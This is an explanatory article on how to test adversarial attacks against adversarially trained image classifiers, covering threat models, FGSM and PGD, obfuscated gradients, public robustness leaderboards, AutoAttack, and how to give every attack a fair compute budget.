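# Testing attacks against adversarially trained models

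## What an attack test measures, and why an undefended model is a poor target

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual example is a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, although a person sees no difference. An attack is a procedure for finding such inputs. Many attacks now exist, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain in *AttackBench* that each new one comes with experiments in which it beats its predecessors, under conditions that differ from paper to paper. To make a claim of improvement convincing, researchers often run the attack on a model hardened by adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has altered to raise the model's loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce.

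Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 images set aside for testing.

### Threat models and limits on change

A threat model states what the attacker may know, what the attacker may change, and what resources the attacker may use. It also states the goal, which may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for a different one.

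For images, the limit is normally a number, ε, that caps the size of the change, and the size depends on the norm used to measure it. For example, an attacker might darken one pixel of a two-pixel image from 100 to 92 and brighten the other from 150 to 158, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The L-infinity norm of this change is the largest single alteration, 8. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the alterations, 16. An L-infinity limit therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. Under an L1 or L2 limit, changing more pixels leaves less room to change each one, but the attacker can change a few pixels by a large amount.

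Papers often rescale brightness to the range 0 to 1, so an L-infinity limit of 8 levels becomes 8/255, the customary value on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses an L2 limit of 0.5 on the same dataset. Scores under the two limits measure robustness to different sets of changes, so they are not directly comparable.

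Researchers keep ε small because they assume that such a small change will not alter the input's true class. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not keep to these mathematical limits, but argue that a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail outside them too.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute anything from them. A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters, and may only be able to send queries and read back probabilities or just the top label. An attacker who can't query the target while building the attack can build it on another model and then try the results on the target, which is called a transfer attack.

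### The one-step attack and its repeated form

Training computes how the loss changes with the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. White-box attacks mostly use the same method, but they keep the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes with the pixels, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

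x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

Suppose a classifier for two-pixel images computes the score s = (2x₁ − x₂ − 40)/10 and answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image (100, 150) shows a cat. Its score is 1, so the classifier is right, and its loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), is 0.31. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.054, +0.027), so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, multiplies them by ε = 8, and adds the result to the image. The new image is (92, 158). Its score is −1.4, so the classifier answers "dog", and the loss rises to 1.62.

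The second pixel has half the weight of the first but moves just as far, because an L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately and the attack can push them all to the edge. Goodfellow and colleagues see this as the source of the whole problem. If a linear score has n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the attack shifts the score by εmn. In the example that is 8 × 0.15 × 2 = 2.4, the drop from 1 to −1.4. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,536 times as many inputs, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large shift in the score.

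Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, of size α, and computes a fresh gradient before each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted region. With α = 2, the first step takes (100, 150) to (98, 152) and the score to 0.4, which is still "cat". The second step reaches (96, 154) and a score of −0.2, which is "dog". After four steps the image is at (92, 158), the corner that FGSM reached in one step. A fifth step would go to (90, 160), beyond the limit of 8, so the projection would return the image to (92, 158). In practice, people often start PGD from a random point inside the permitted region instead of from the original image.

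The extra steps don't help on this toy classifier, since the slope is the same everywhere; Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for this sort of model. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it eight levels away, and FGSM computes the gradient only once. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible adversarial example. Extra steps do help against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

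### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as a single formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that most increases the current model's loss on a given image. The outer minimization is the search for weights that keep the loss low even after that change.

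Training alternates between attacking the model and updating its weights. The inner loop runs an attack on each image in a batch; for CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8. The outer loop then updates the weights as in ordinary training, but on the altered images with their original, correct labels. Because each update changes the model slightly, the inner loop has to run a new attack for the next batch.

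Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies updating the weights this way. For a smooth function, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions, because common components are not smooth and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied on observing that the loss fell steadily anyway. A poor inner loop can still spoil the result. When they used FGSM in the inner loop with a large ε, the network fitted itself to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD.

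### Why accuracy under attack is only an upper bound

Ideally, a test would measure a model's true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that no permitted change can make it misclassify. But checking every change is infeasible for a network of any size. If brightness levels are whole numbers and ε = 8, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 settings, giving up to 17³⁰⁷² candidate images.

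An attack examines a minute fraction of these. If it finds one that the model gets wrong, that settles the matter for the image in question. If it finds none, either there is none or the attack missed it, and accuracy under attack counts both cases as successes for the model. Hence, for every attack,

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

with equality only if the attack succeeds wherever success is possible. Ordinary test accuracy behaves differently: a random sample of images is as likely to flatter a model as to slight it, and a larger sample shrinks the error. Errors in an attack test all lean the same way, and adding images does not help.

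*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this gap the model's "obscurity" to a particular attack. A defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its original evaluation but less than 10% under the paper's stronger attack. An ImageNet defence that filtered noise out of the image fell from 75% to zero. Some published scores were impossible, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into the same uniform grey square. Mądry and colleagues mention one such score of 70% at ε = 0.7, obtained with FGSM alone.

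Pooling several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, since different attacks break different images. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on the network from Mądry and colleagues, and each attack alone left an accuracy between 44.28% and 53.10%. Counting an image as lost when any of the four broke it lowered the figure to 44.04%. It is usually unknown how far such a figure is above the true robust accuracy. For some specially built networks, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound as well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists one with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. However, that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

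### Why strong attacks tie on an undefended model

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, ran the same attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one trained normally and the other by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The attacks labelled CW use PGD with a different loss, from Carlini and Wagner. All the attacks are white-box, with ε = 8.

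| Attack | Accuracy left, ordinary network | Accuracy left, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 85.7% |
| FGSM | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0% | 45.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| CW, 20 steps | 0.0% | 45.7% |
| CW, 100 steps | 0.0% | 45.4% |

In the middle column, the model's accuracy is zero under every attack stronger than FGSM. Accuracy cannot go lower, so an attack better than ten-step PGD would get the same result. On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained network also falls from 94.78% to 0.0% under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled as a standard test. Under the same test, the network from Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 44.04%, and the network at the top of the leaderboard has 73.71%.

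In the right-hand column, PGD with 10 steps and PGD with 100 steps differ by only 0.3 points, or about 30 test images. That gap alone is too small to rank the attacks confidently, but it is larger than the difference in the middle column.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers need to know, concludes that attackers who cannot see inside an undefended model can still bring its accuracy close to 0% with queries alone. This leaves little room to compare strong attacks. A model that attacks rarely break is also a poor target for comparison. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers at the tight perturbation limit of 4/255. Three recent attacks had success rates between 81% and 90% on an undefended network, but every attack tested stayed below 17% on an adversarially trained one. A useful target's accuracy under attack is well above zero and well below its accuracy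 on clean inputs.

Undefended models are still useful for exposing attacks that do not work. In the table, FGSM is visibly weak because it fails on more than a third of the images. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on models already known to be insecure, and note that every attack should eventually succeed on every image if there is no limit on how much it can change the image. In *AttackBench*, one library's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only 7.7% of images against an undefended network with no such limit, which points to a fault in the attack or its code.

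Undefended models can still be used to rank strong attacks if each attack is scored by the smallest change it needs. The tie comes from scoring attacks at a fixed ε. Cinà and colleagues scored them by distance, giving 100 to an attack that matches the smallest change found by any attack in their benchmark. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network under the L-infinity norm, a targeted variant of PGD scored 99.5, one version of ordinary PGD 96.9 and FGSM 56.2, even though all three fooled the network on almost every image when the size of the change was not limited.

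That ranking may not carry over to defended models. Under the L2 norm, an attack called ALMA tied for first place on the undefended network with a score of 98.9. It scored 98.4 on one adversarially trained network and 62.5 on another trained with a different variant of the method. Someone who tested only the undefended network could not have predicted the 62.5.

### Strength of the defence or strength of the attack

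Running an attack on a model once gives a single accuracy figure. As Uesato and colleagues observe, a high figure may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. How to interpret it depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. RobustBench holds the attack fixed and varies the model to learn which defence is strongest. To learn which attack is strongest, the experimenter holds the model and the threat model fixed and varies the attack, as in the right-hand column of the table.

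Each defence's score is only an upper bound on its robustness. When defences are compared, their scores may overstate the truth by different amounts, so the ranking can be wrong. Zhang and Wang's defence kept 60.6% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with the 44.8% they measured for the network trained by the older method. Under AutoAttack, their defence fell to 36.64%, below the 44.04% of the network from Mądry and colleagues.

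A model's true robust accuracy is unknown, but it is the same for every attack tested on that model, so the attack that leaves the lower accuracy has come closer to it. No later discovery can reverse that result for the same model and images, though the ranking may change on another model. Croce and Hein found that on the network from Mądry and colleagues, FAB, an attack that uses gradients, left 44.75% accuracy, while Square Attack, which does not use them, left 53.10%. On a network whose defence disrupts gradients, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

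## Why adversarial training became the reference defence

To rank attacks, researchers need a defended model that they can all attack and that no attack breaks completely. Between 2017 and 2020, adversarial training became the usual choice, largely because most competing defences failed under careful attack.

### What a reference defence needs

A reference defence has to leave some accuracy under attack, because if every attack reduces accuracy to zero, they all tie. That accuracy should not collapse under a stronger attack than the designers tried. The model's gradients have to be informative, so that steps along them raise the loss, and its weights have to be public.

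A defence without informative gradients is a poor reference for comparing attacks. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The designers wrote a special attack for this encoding, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the accuracy of the same kind of network to 0%. If researchers had adopted it as their reference model, an attack's ranking would have depended mainly on whether it had a trick for the encoding.

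Public weights matter because two networks trained by the same recipe can give different scores. Zhang and Wang measured 44.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on their adversarially trained network. *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists 47.04% for its own network under the same number of steps. Differences in the attack's settings may explain part of the gap, but it is wider than the gaps between most strong attacks, so comparing an attack on one network with an attack on the other would not show which is stronger.

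### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They tested each one under the threat model its designers had stated, using between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps.

Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The attackers needed a different remedy for each way of spoiling the gradient:

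- Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression or thermometer encoding. The attackers ran the network normally to get its answer, but swapped in a smooth approximation of that step when they computed the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, and the approximation can be "do nothing". The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps.
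- Other defences randomise the image or the network, and the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attackers averaged the gradient over many draws. One defence, which resized and padded images at random, had kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging brought the accuracy to 0.0%.
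- A few defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. One remedy is to search only among images that the chain would leave unchanged, which removes the need to differentiate through it.

Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two defences that withstood the attacks both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% at a limit of 0.031, in line with their claims. Cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on examples made against a first, kept 15% at 0.015. Its designers had claimed only about 16%, and the Mądry network keeps more than 70% at that smaller limit. Of these two defences, then, only the Mądry network had much accuracy left for attackers to reduce.

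The study also lists symptoms of masked gradients: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, raising ε does not help the attacker, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Athalye and colleagues saw no sign of obfuscated gradients in the Mądry defence, and they note that its designers had run all of these checks. The CIFAR-10 challenge scores that Mądry and colleagues published are consistent with this, as the model's accuracy was lower under 20-step PGD (47.04%) than under FGSM (55.55%) or the best black-box attack (63.39%).

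Mądry and colleagues had another reason to trust the gradients. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD should also withstand other attacks that rely on gradients alone.

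### Thirteen more defences, and what adversarial training added to them

By 2020 nearly every new defence had withstood an adaptive attack by its own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences to cover different ideas, and circumvented them all. They needed no new techniques. In most cases they simplified the designers' own attack, corrected its loss function and ran it for longer.

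One of the thirteen was a group of networks trained to make their predictions differ. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit (ε) of 0.01, using attacks with ten steps of ε/10 each. Ten steps of that size reach the limit only if they all go in the same direction. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%, and using a different attack on the remaining images reduced it to 0%. On the Mądry network, going from 20 steps of PGD to ten restarts of the same attack reduced accuracy from 47.04% to 45.21%. The initial accuracies of the two defences were similar, although the limit for the Mądry network was three times as large.

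Plain adversarial training was not among the thirteen. It served as the baseline, so the study is not a fresh test of it. Mądry was also one of the study's four authors. What the study does test is whether other ideas improve on adversarial training when designers combine the two, and several made it worse or added almost nothing:

| Addition to adversarial training | Accuracy the designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
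|---|---|---|
| Keep only the largest activations in each layer (k-WTA) | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Average predictions over random blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| Classify with one adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

All three rows are for CIFAR-10. For the blending defence, the baseline without the addition scored 42.5%, so the gain was 1.4 points instead of the apparent 14.5. The detectors ended slightly below standard adversarial training.

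Adding a defence to adversarial training can destroy existing robustness if the addition masks the gradients. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples during training too, so the network never learns to resist them. Athalye and colleagues had seen the same thing with thermometer encoding. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy but kept only 30% under their attack, less than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training therefore works as a reference only if the attack used in training works, and training against single-step attacks has sometimes only appeared to succeed.

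### A wider field of attacks and defences

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) ran the same attacks on every model, whereas the two studies above set out to break particular defences. It tested 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Two of the 16 were undefended networks, included for comparison. The study used 15 attacks, counting three of them twice because they ran both as white-box and as transfer attacks.

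The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for one white-box attack, BIM, and one black-box attack, NATTACK, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. BIM is nearly the same as PGD. NATTACK uses only the model's output probabilities to gradually find which random changes are likely to fool it.

| Model | Unaltered images | BIM (white-box) | NATTACK (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
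| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| Training with a provable guarantee | 66.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% |
| Random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 23.5% | 48.6% |
| Group of diverse networks | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepDefense, a penalty during training | 79.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

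The two adversarially trained networks kept the most accuracy under BIM. On ImageNet, the model most robust to white-box attack was also trained on PGD examples.

Comparing the columns also helps check the gradients. NATTACK does not use the model's gradients, yet it beat BIM by almost ten points on the group of diverse networks, which is one of the symptoms listed above. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced this defence to 0% accuracy at a third of this perturbation limit. On the network trained with PGD, the two attacks came within 0.3 points of each other. On TRADES, NATTACK did better by one point, a gap small enough to suggest that BIM had simply stopped before it converged.

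The network defended with random noise kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, a query attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, compared with 66.7% for TRADES. The noise makes these gradient estimates less reliable, but a white-box attacker can average it out, which reduced the network's accuracy to 23.5%. Someone who ran only query attacks would have wrongly chosen random noise over TRADES as the reference defence.

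This comparison somewhat favoured adversarial training, since Dong and colleagues deliberately included defences that others had already broken, to see how they behaved under different threat models. The ranking of the defences that held up also depended on the limit. TRADES was more accurate than ordinary PGD training at a limit of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy over a range of limits, and they warn that later results may overturn their findings. Adversarial training still features prominently among the entries on RobustBench.

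### The public challenges

The studies so far tested many defences against a few attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead invited anyone to attack one fixed, adversarially trained network. The network classified MNIST digits, and attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

At first the organisers published the training code and the design of the network but kept the weights secret. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, so that anyone could later confirm they had not swapped the network. Entrants sent in altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the organisers ran the network on them. The best entry in this black-box round reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The organisers released the weights in October 2017. In November they opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks, which they closed to new entries in May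 2022.

Some of its entries, with the number of images the network got wrong:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy left | Images wrong, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Nov 2017 | 96.36% | 364 |
| PGD, 100 steps | Nov 2017 | 92.52% | 748 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | Nov 2017 | 89.62% | 1,038 |
| MultiTargeted | Aug 2019 | 88.36% | 1,164 |
| Square Attack | Jan 2020 | 88.25% | 1,175 |
| PGD with diversified starts | Feb 2020 | 88.13% | 1,187 |
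| Guided Local Attack | Aug 2021 | 88.00% | 1,200 |

The counts include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, about 120 for the MNIST network in the original paper. FGSM found fewer than a third of the failures that the best attack found. Taking 100 steps instead of one added 384 images, and 50 restarts added another 290. New attacks developed over almost four years added 162 more.

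Restarts help because PGD climbs whichever slope it starts on. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a single input value and three classes. Moving the value right raises the score of one wrong class, but never above that of the correct class, while moving it left raises the score of the other wrong class enough to overtake. PGD raises whichever wrong class is ahead, so a run that starts on the right keeps moving right and fails. With random starts, one run succeeds half the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Their MultiTargeted attack uses one run for each wrong class, so two runs always succeed here. They prove that the method always finds the best attack on a linear model if it has a run for each wrong class and the permitted region has no dents or holes,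 but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

Random restarts can also waste computation. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that random starting points have different pixels but produce almost the same network outputs. They began each run with two steps that push the outputs in a random direction. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, this spread the outputs at the starting points about 15 times as far apart, and PGD found more adversarial examples with the same computation.

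### Why the top entries barely differ

The top two entries on the MNIST leaderboard are four images apart, and the top eight are within 42 images of each other. All of them are approaching the same lower limit, the network's true robust accuracy. Once an attack has broken most of the images that can be broken, even a much better method can break only a few more.

What remains depends heavily on computing time and tuning. Gowal and colleagues got ordinary PGD down to 88.21% by tuning its settings and running 1,000 steps with 1,800 restarts. That took up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image, 360 times as many as the organisers' own 50-restart entry, and succeeded on 141 more images. Their new method, MultiTargeted, left 88.36% with the same budget, so careful tuning of the old attack helped more than the new method on this network. Chance also affects the results. When Tashiro and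 colleagues ran a version of their attack that needed less computation three times, the results varied by about 0.05 percentage points, or five images, which is more than the gap between first and second place.

A gap of several hundred images on this leaderboard is good evidence that one attack is stronger than another against this network, but a gap of five is good evidence only if both attacks had the same budget and the runs were repeated.

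The CIFAR-10 challenge followed the same pattern, with changes limited to 8 brightness levels. The best entry by August 2018 reduced the model's accuracy to 44.71%, 2.3 points lower than 20-step PGD did. MultiTargeted then reduced it to 44.03%, and PGD with diversified starts to 44.00%, a difference of three images. PGD with diversified starts deserves more credit here than that margin suggests, because it took 3,000 gradient steps per image, while MultiTargeted took 180,000.

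The CIFAR-10 network seems to be a better reference than the MNIST network because its gradients are more reliable. On MNIST, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy more than PGD with 50 restarts. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a symptom of masked gradients, but the symptom is mild here because better-tuned gradient attacks beat Square Attack. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, Square Attack was much weaker than the gradient attacks.

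Attackers can also gain by tuning their attacks to a single fixed target. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, describes a competition that instead encouraged attacks that work against a wide range of defences while seeing only the model's final decision.

### Surviving attacks is not proof

Every defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also withstood some attacks. They state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Adversarial training is more open to this suspicion than most defences, because its designers train the network against PGD and then report that it withstands PGD. Athalye and colleagues also point out that attackers have the easier task, because they need to find only one attack that works, while the defender would have to show that none exists. Only formal verification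 can show that.

The record supports a weaker claim about two networks, each tested at one perturbation limit. Anyone could download the weights, and a public leaderboard ranked the attacks. Attackers tried other loss functions, other starting points and, on MNIST at least, an attack that used no gradients. These efforts brought the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy about three points below what 20-step PGD had found in 2017, and the MNIST network's less than two points below the result of PGD with 50 restarts. The conjecture that other gradient attacks would do little better than PGD has held up approximately, provided that PGD gets enough restarts. Future attacks might still do better, and these results are little guide to robustness against other kinds of change. Athalye and colleagues warn that training on L-infinity examples gives only limited robustness under other norms, although Dong and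 colleagues found that some of it carries over to L2.

The weaker claim is mostly enough for ranking attacks. An attack that leaves the CIFAR-10 challenge network with 55% accuracy has missed at least 1,100 images that other attacks broke, whether or not the network has further weaknesses. A new attack that left 10% accuracy would rightly top the leaderboard, but the order of the older attacks would then mean much less, because the differences between them would cover only a small share of the images an attacker could have broken.

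## Setting up and scoring a test with full access to the model

A white-box test needs reference models, the same computing budget for every attack, an established attack for comparison, and a scoring method. Any of these choices can change which attack ranks highest.

### Choosing the reference models

Experimenters should pick reference models trained with the same norm and about the same limit as the test, because robustness under one norm may not carry over to another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ran AutoAttack on the same networks under several norms. One CIFAR-10 network trained for the L-infinity norm kept 66.5% accuracy under that norm at a limit of 8/255, but only 9.1% under the L1 norm at a limit of 12. Another network, trained against attacks that alter a limited number of values by any amount, had 0.0% accuracy in the L-infinity test, so every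 competent attack would get the same score on it.

Reference models usually come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Each leaderboard fixes the norm and the limit in advance: 8/255 (L-infinity) or 0.5 (L2) on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (L-infinity) on ImageNet. A companion library, the Model Zoo, downloads most of the listed networks by name, so two experimenters can easily attack the same weights.

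The organisers exclude three kinds of classifier because no standard attack tests them reliably: those whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image they process. Success on the listed models is therefore little evidence that an attack works against the excluded kinds.

Testing an attack on one model is not enough. Croce and colleagues criticise testing new attacks only on the network from Mądry and colleagues and on TRADES, because researchers have attacked these two so often that some attacks may be fitted to their peculiarities. Which of two strong attacks works better can also depend on the network. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a group of attacks they had assembled. On one L-infinity network, their group left 57.4% accuracy and AutoAttack left 57.6%, while on another the shares were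 51.5% and 51.0%.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the listed networks differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images, which makes it hard to tell how much of a score is due to the training method. This wide variety is useful for comparing attacks, though, provided that every attack is tested on the same networks.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with undefended ones:

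| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean clean accuracy relative to an undefended model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

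The last column is approximate because about half of the matches pair a network with a related design instead of the same one. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the gap shrinks to 14.0 points for the ten networks with an exact match.

The newest model in the collection dates from 2024, so an attack that does well on the whole list has not been tested against later defences. Older models also tend to be less accurate before any attack. In the L-infinity group, the CIFAR-10 networks from 2019 average 87.0% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 average 91.4%. A sensible selection would include networks of different years and designs.

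### Giving every attack the same budget

Papers often allow each attack the same number of steps, but some attacks do more computation per step than others. A forward pass runs an image through the network to get its output, and a backward pass computes the gradient from that output. A step of PGD uses one of each. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack use two backward passes per step when one would be enough. Cinà and colleagues therefore count passes, and they allow each attack 2,000 per image, or about 1,000 steps of PGD. They wrap the network in code that keeps the count. Once an attack reaches the limit, this code returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress.

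PGD and other fixed-ε attacks are scored by distance using a search for the smallest ε that succeeds. Under the L-infinity norm, the search starts at one brightness level and doubles ε after each failure. If the attack fails at 1, 2 and 4 levels and succeeds at 8, the search next tries 6, the midpoint between the last failure and the success, and keeps halving the interval. The search has ten trials, which share the 2,000 passes. In this example, six trials remain for halving, which narrows the interval from 4 levels to 4/2⁶, or about 0.06.

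Restarts have to count toward the same limit on passes. APGD, an improved version of PGD, starts from five random points by default in ART, a public library of attacks, but from one in the original code. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, the original code scored 90.9 out of 100 and the ART version about 26, because the extra starts used up the passes before the search could reach small values of ε. Restarts can still be worth the passes they use, as they were for PGD on the MNIST challenge network. A fair test lets each attack divide its passes between longer runs and more starts.

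Experimenters should also keep the best result for each image. Many implementations return the image from the last step of a run, which is not always the best one. Cinà and colleagues save the smallest successful change found at any point. The same rule applies across restarts. If two runs each break 50 of 100 images and 46 of those are the same, the attack has broken 54 images.

A new attack can look strong if the attack it is compared with is faulty or badly configured. On ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, the original APGD code scored 39.1 and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97. The two use different loss functions by default. One safeguard is to first run the existing attack on a model with a published result and check that it reproduces that figure, such as AutoAttack's 44.04% on the network from Mądry and colleagues.

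### AutoAttack as the comparison attack

AutoAttack is the natural rival for a new white-box attack, because RobustBench already gives its result for every listed model. Croce and Hein built it from four parts with fixed settings:

1. APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, for one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with a different loss, in nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class.
3. FAB, also in nine runs of 100 steps aimed at different classes. FAB looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss within the limit.
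4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The parts run in this order, and each attacks only the images that the earlier parts failed to break. An image counts as broken if any part succeeds.

APGD addresses a weakness of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size. APGD begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last check. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. In Croce and Hein's tests with the cross-entropy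 loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

The loss in the second part corrects another fault. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Cross-entropy converts the scores to probabilities, and the correct class gets 98.2%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the probability of the correct class now rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient to 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

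DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

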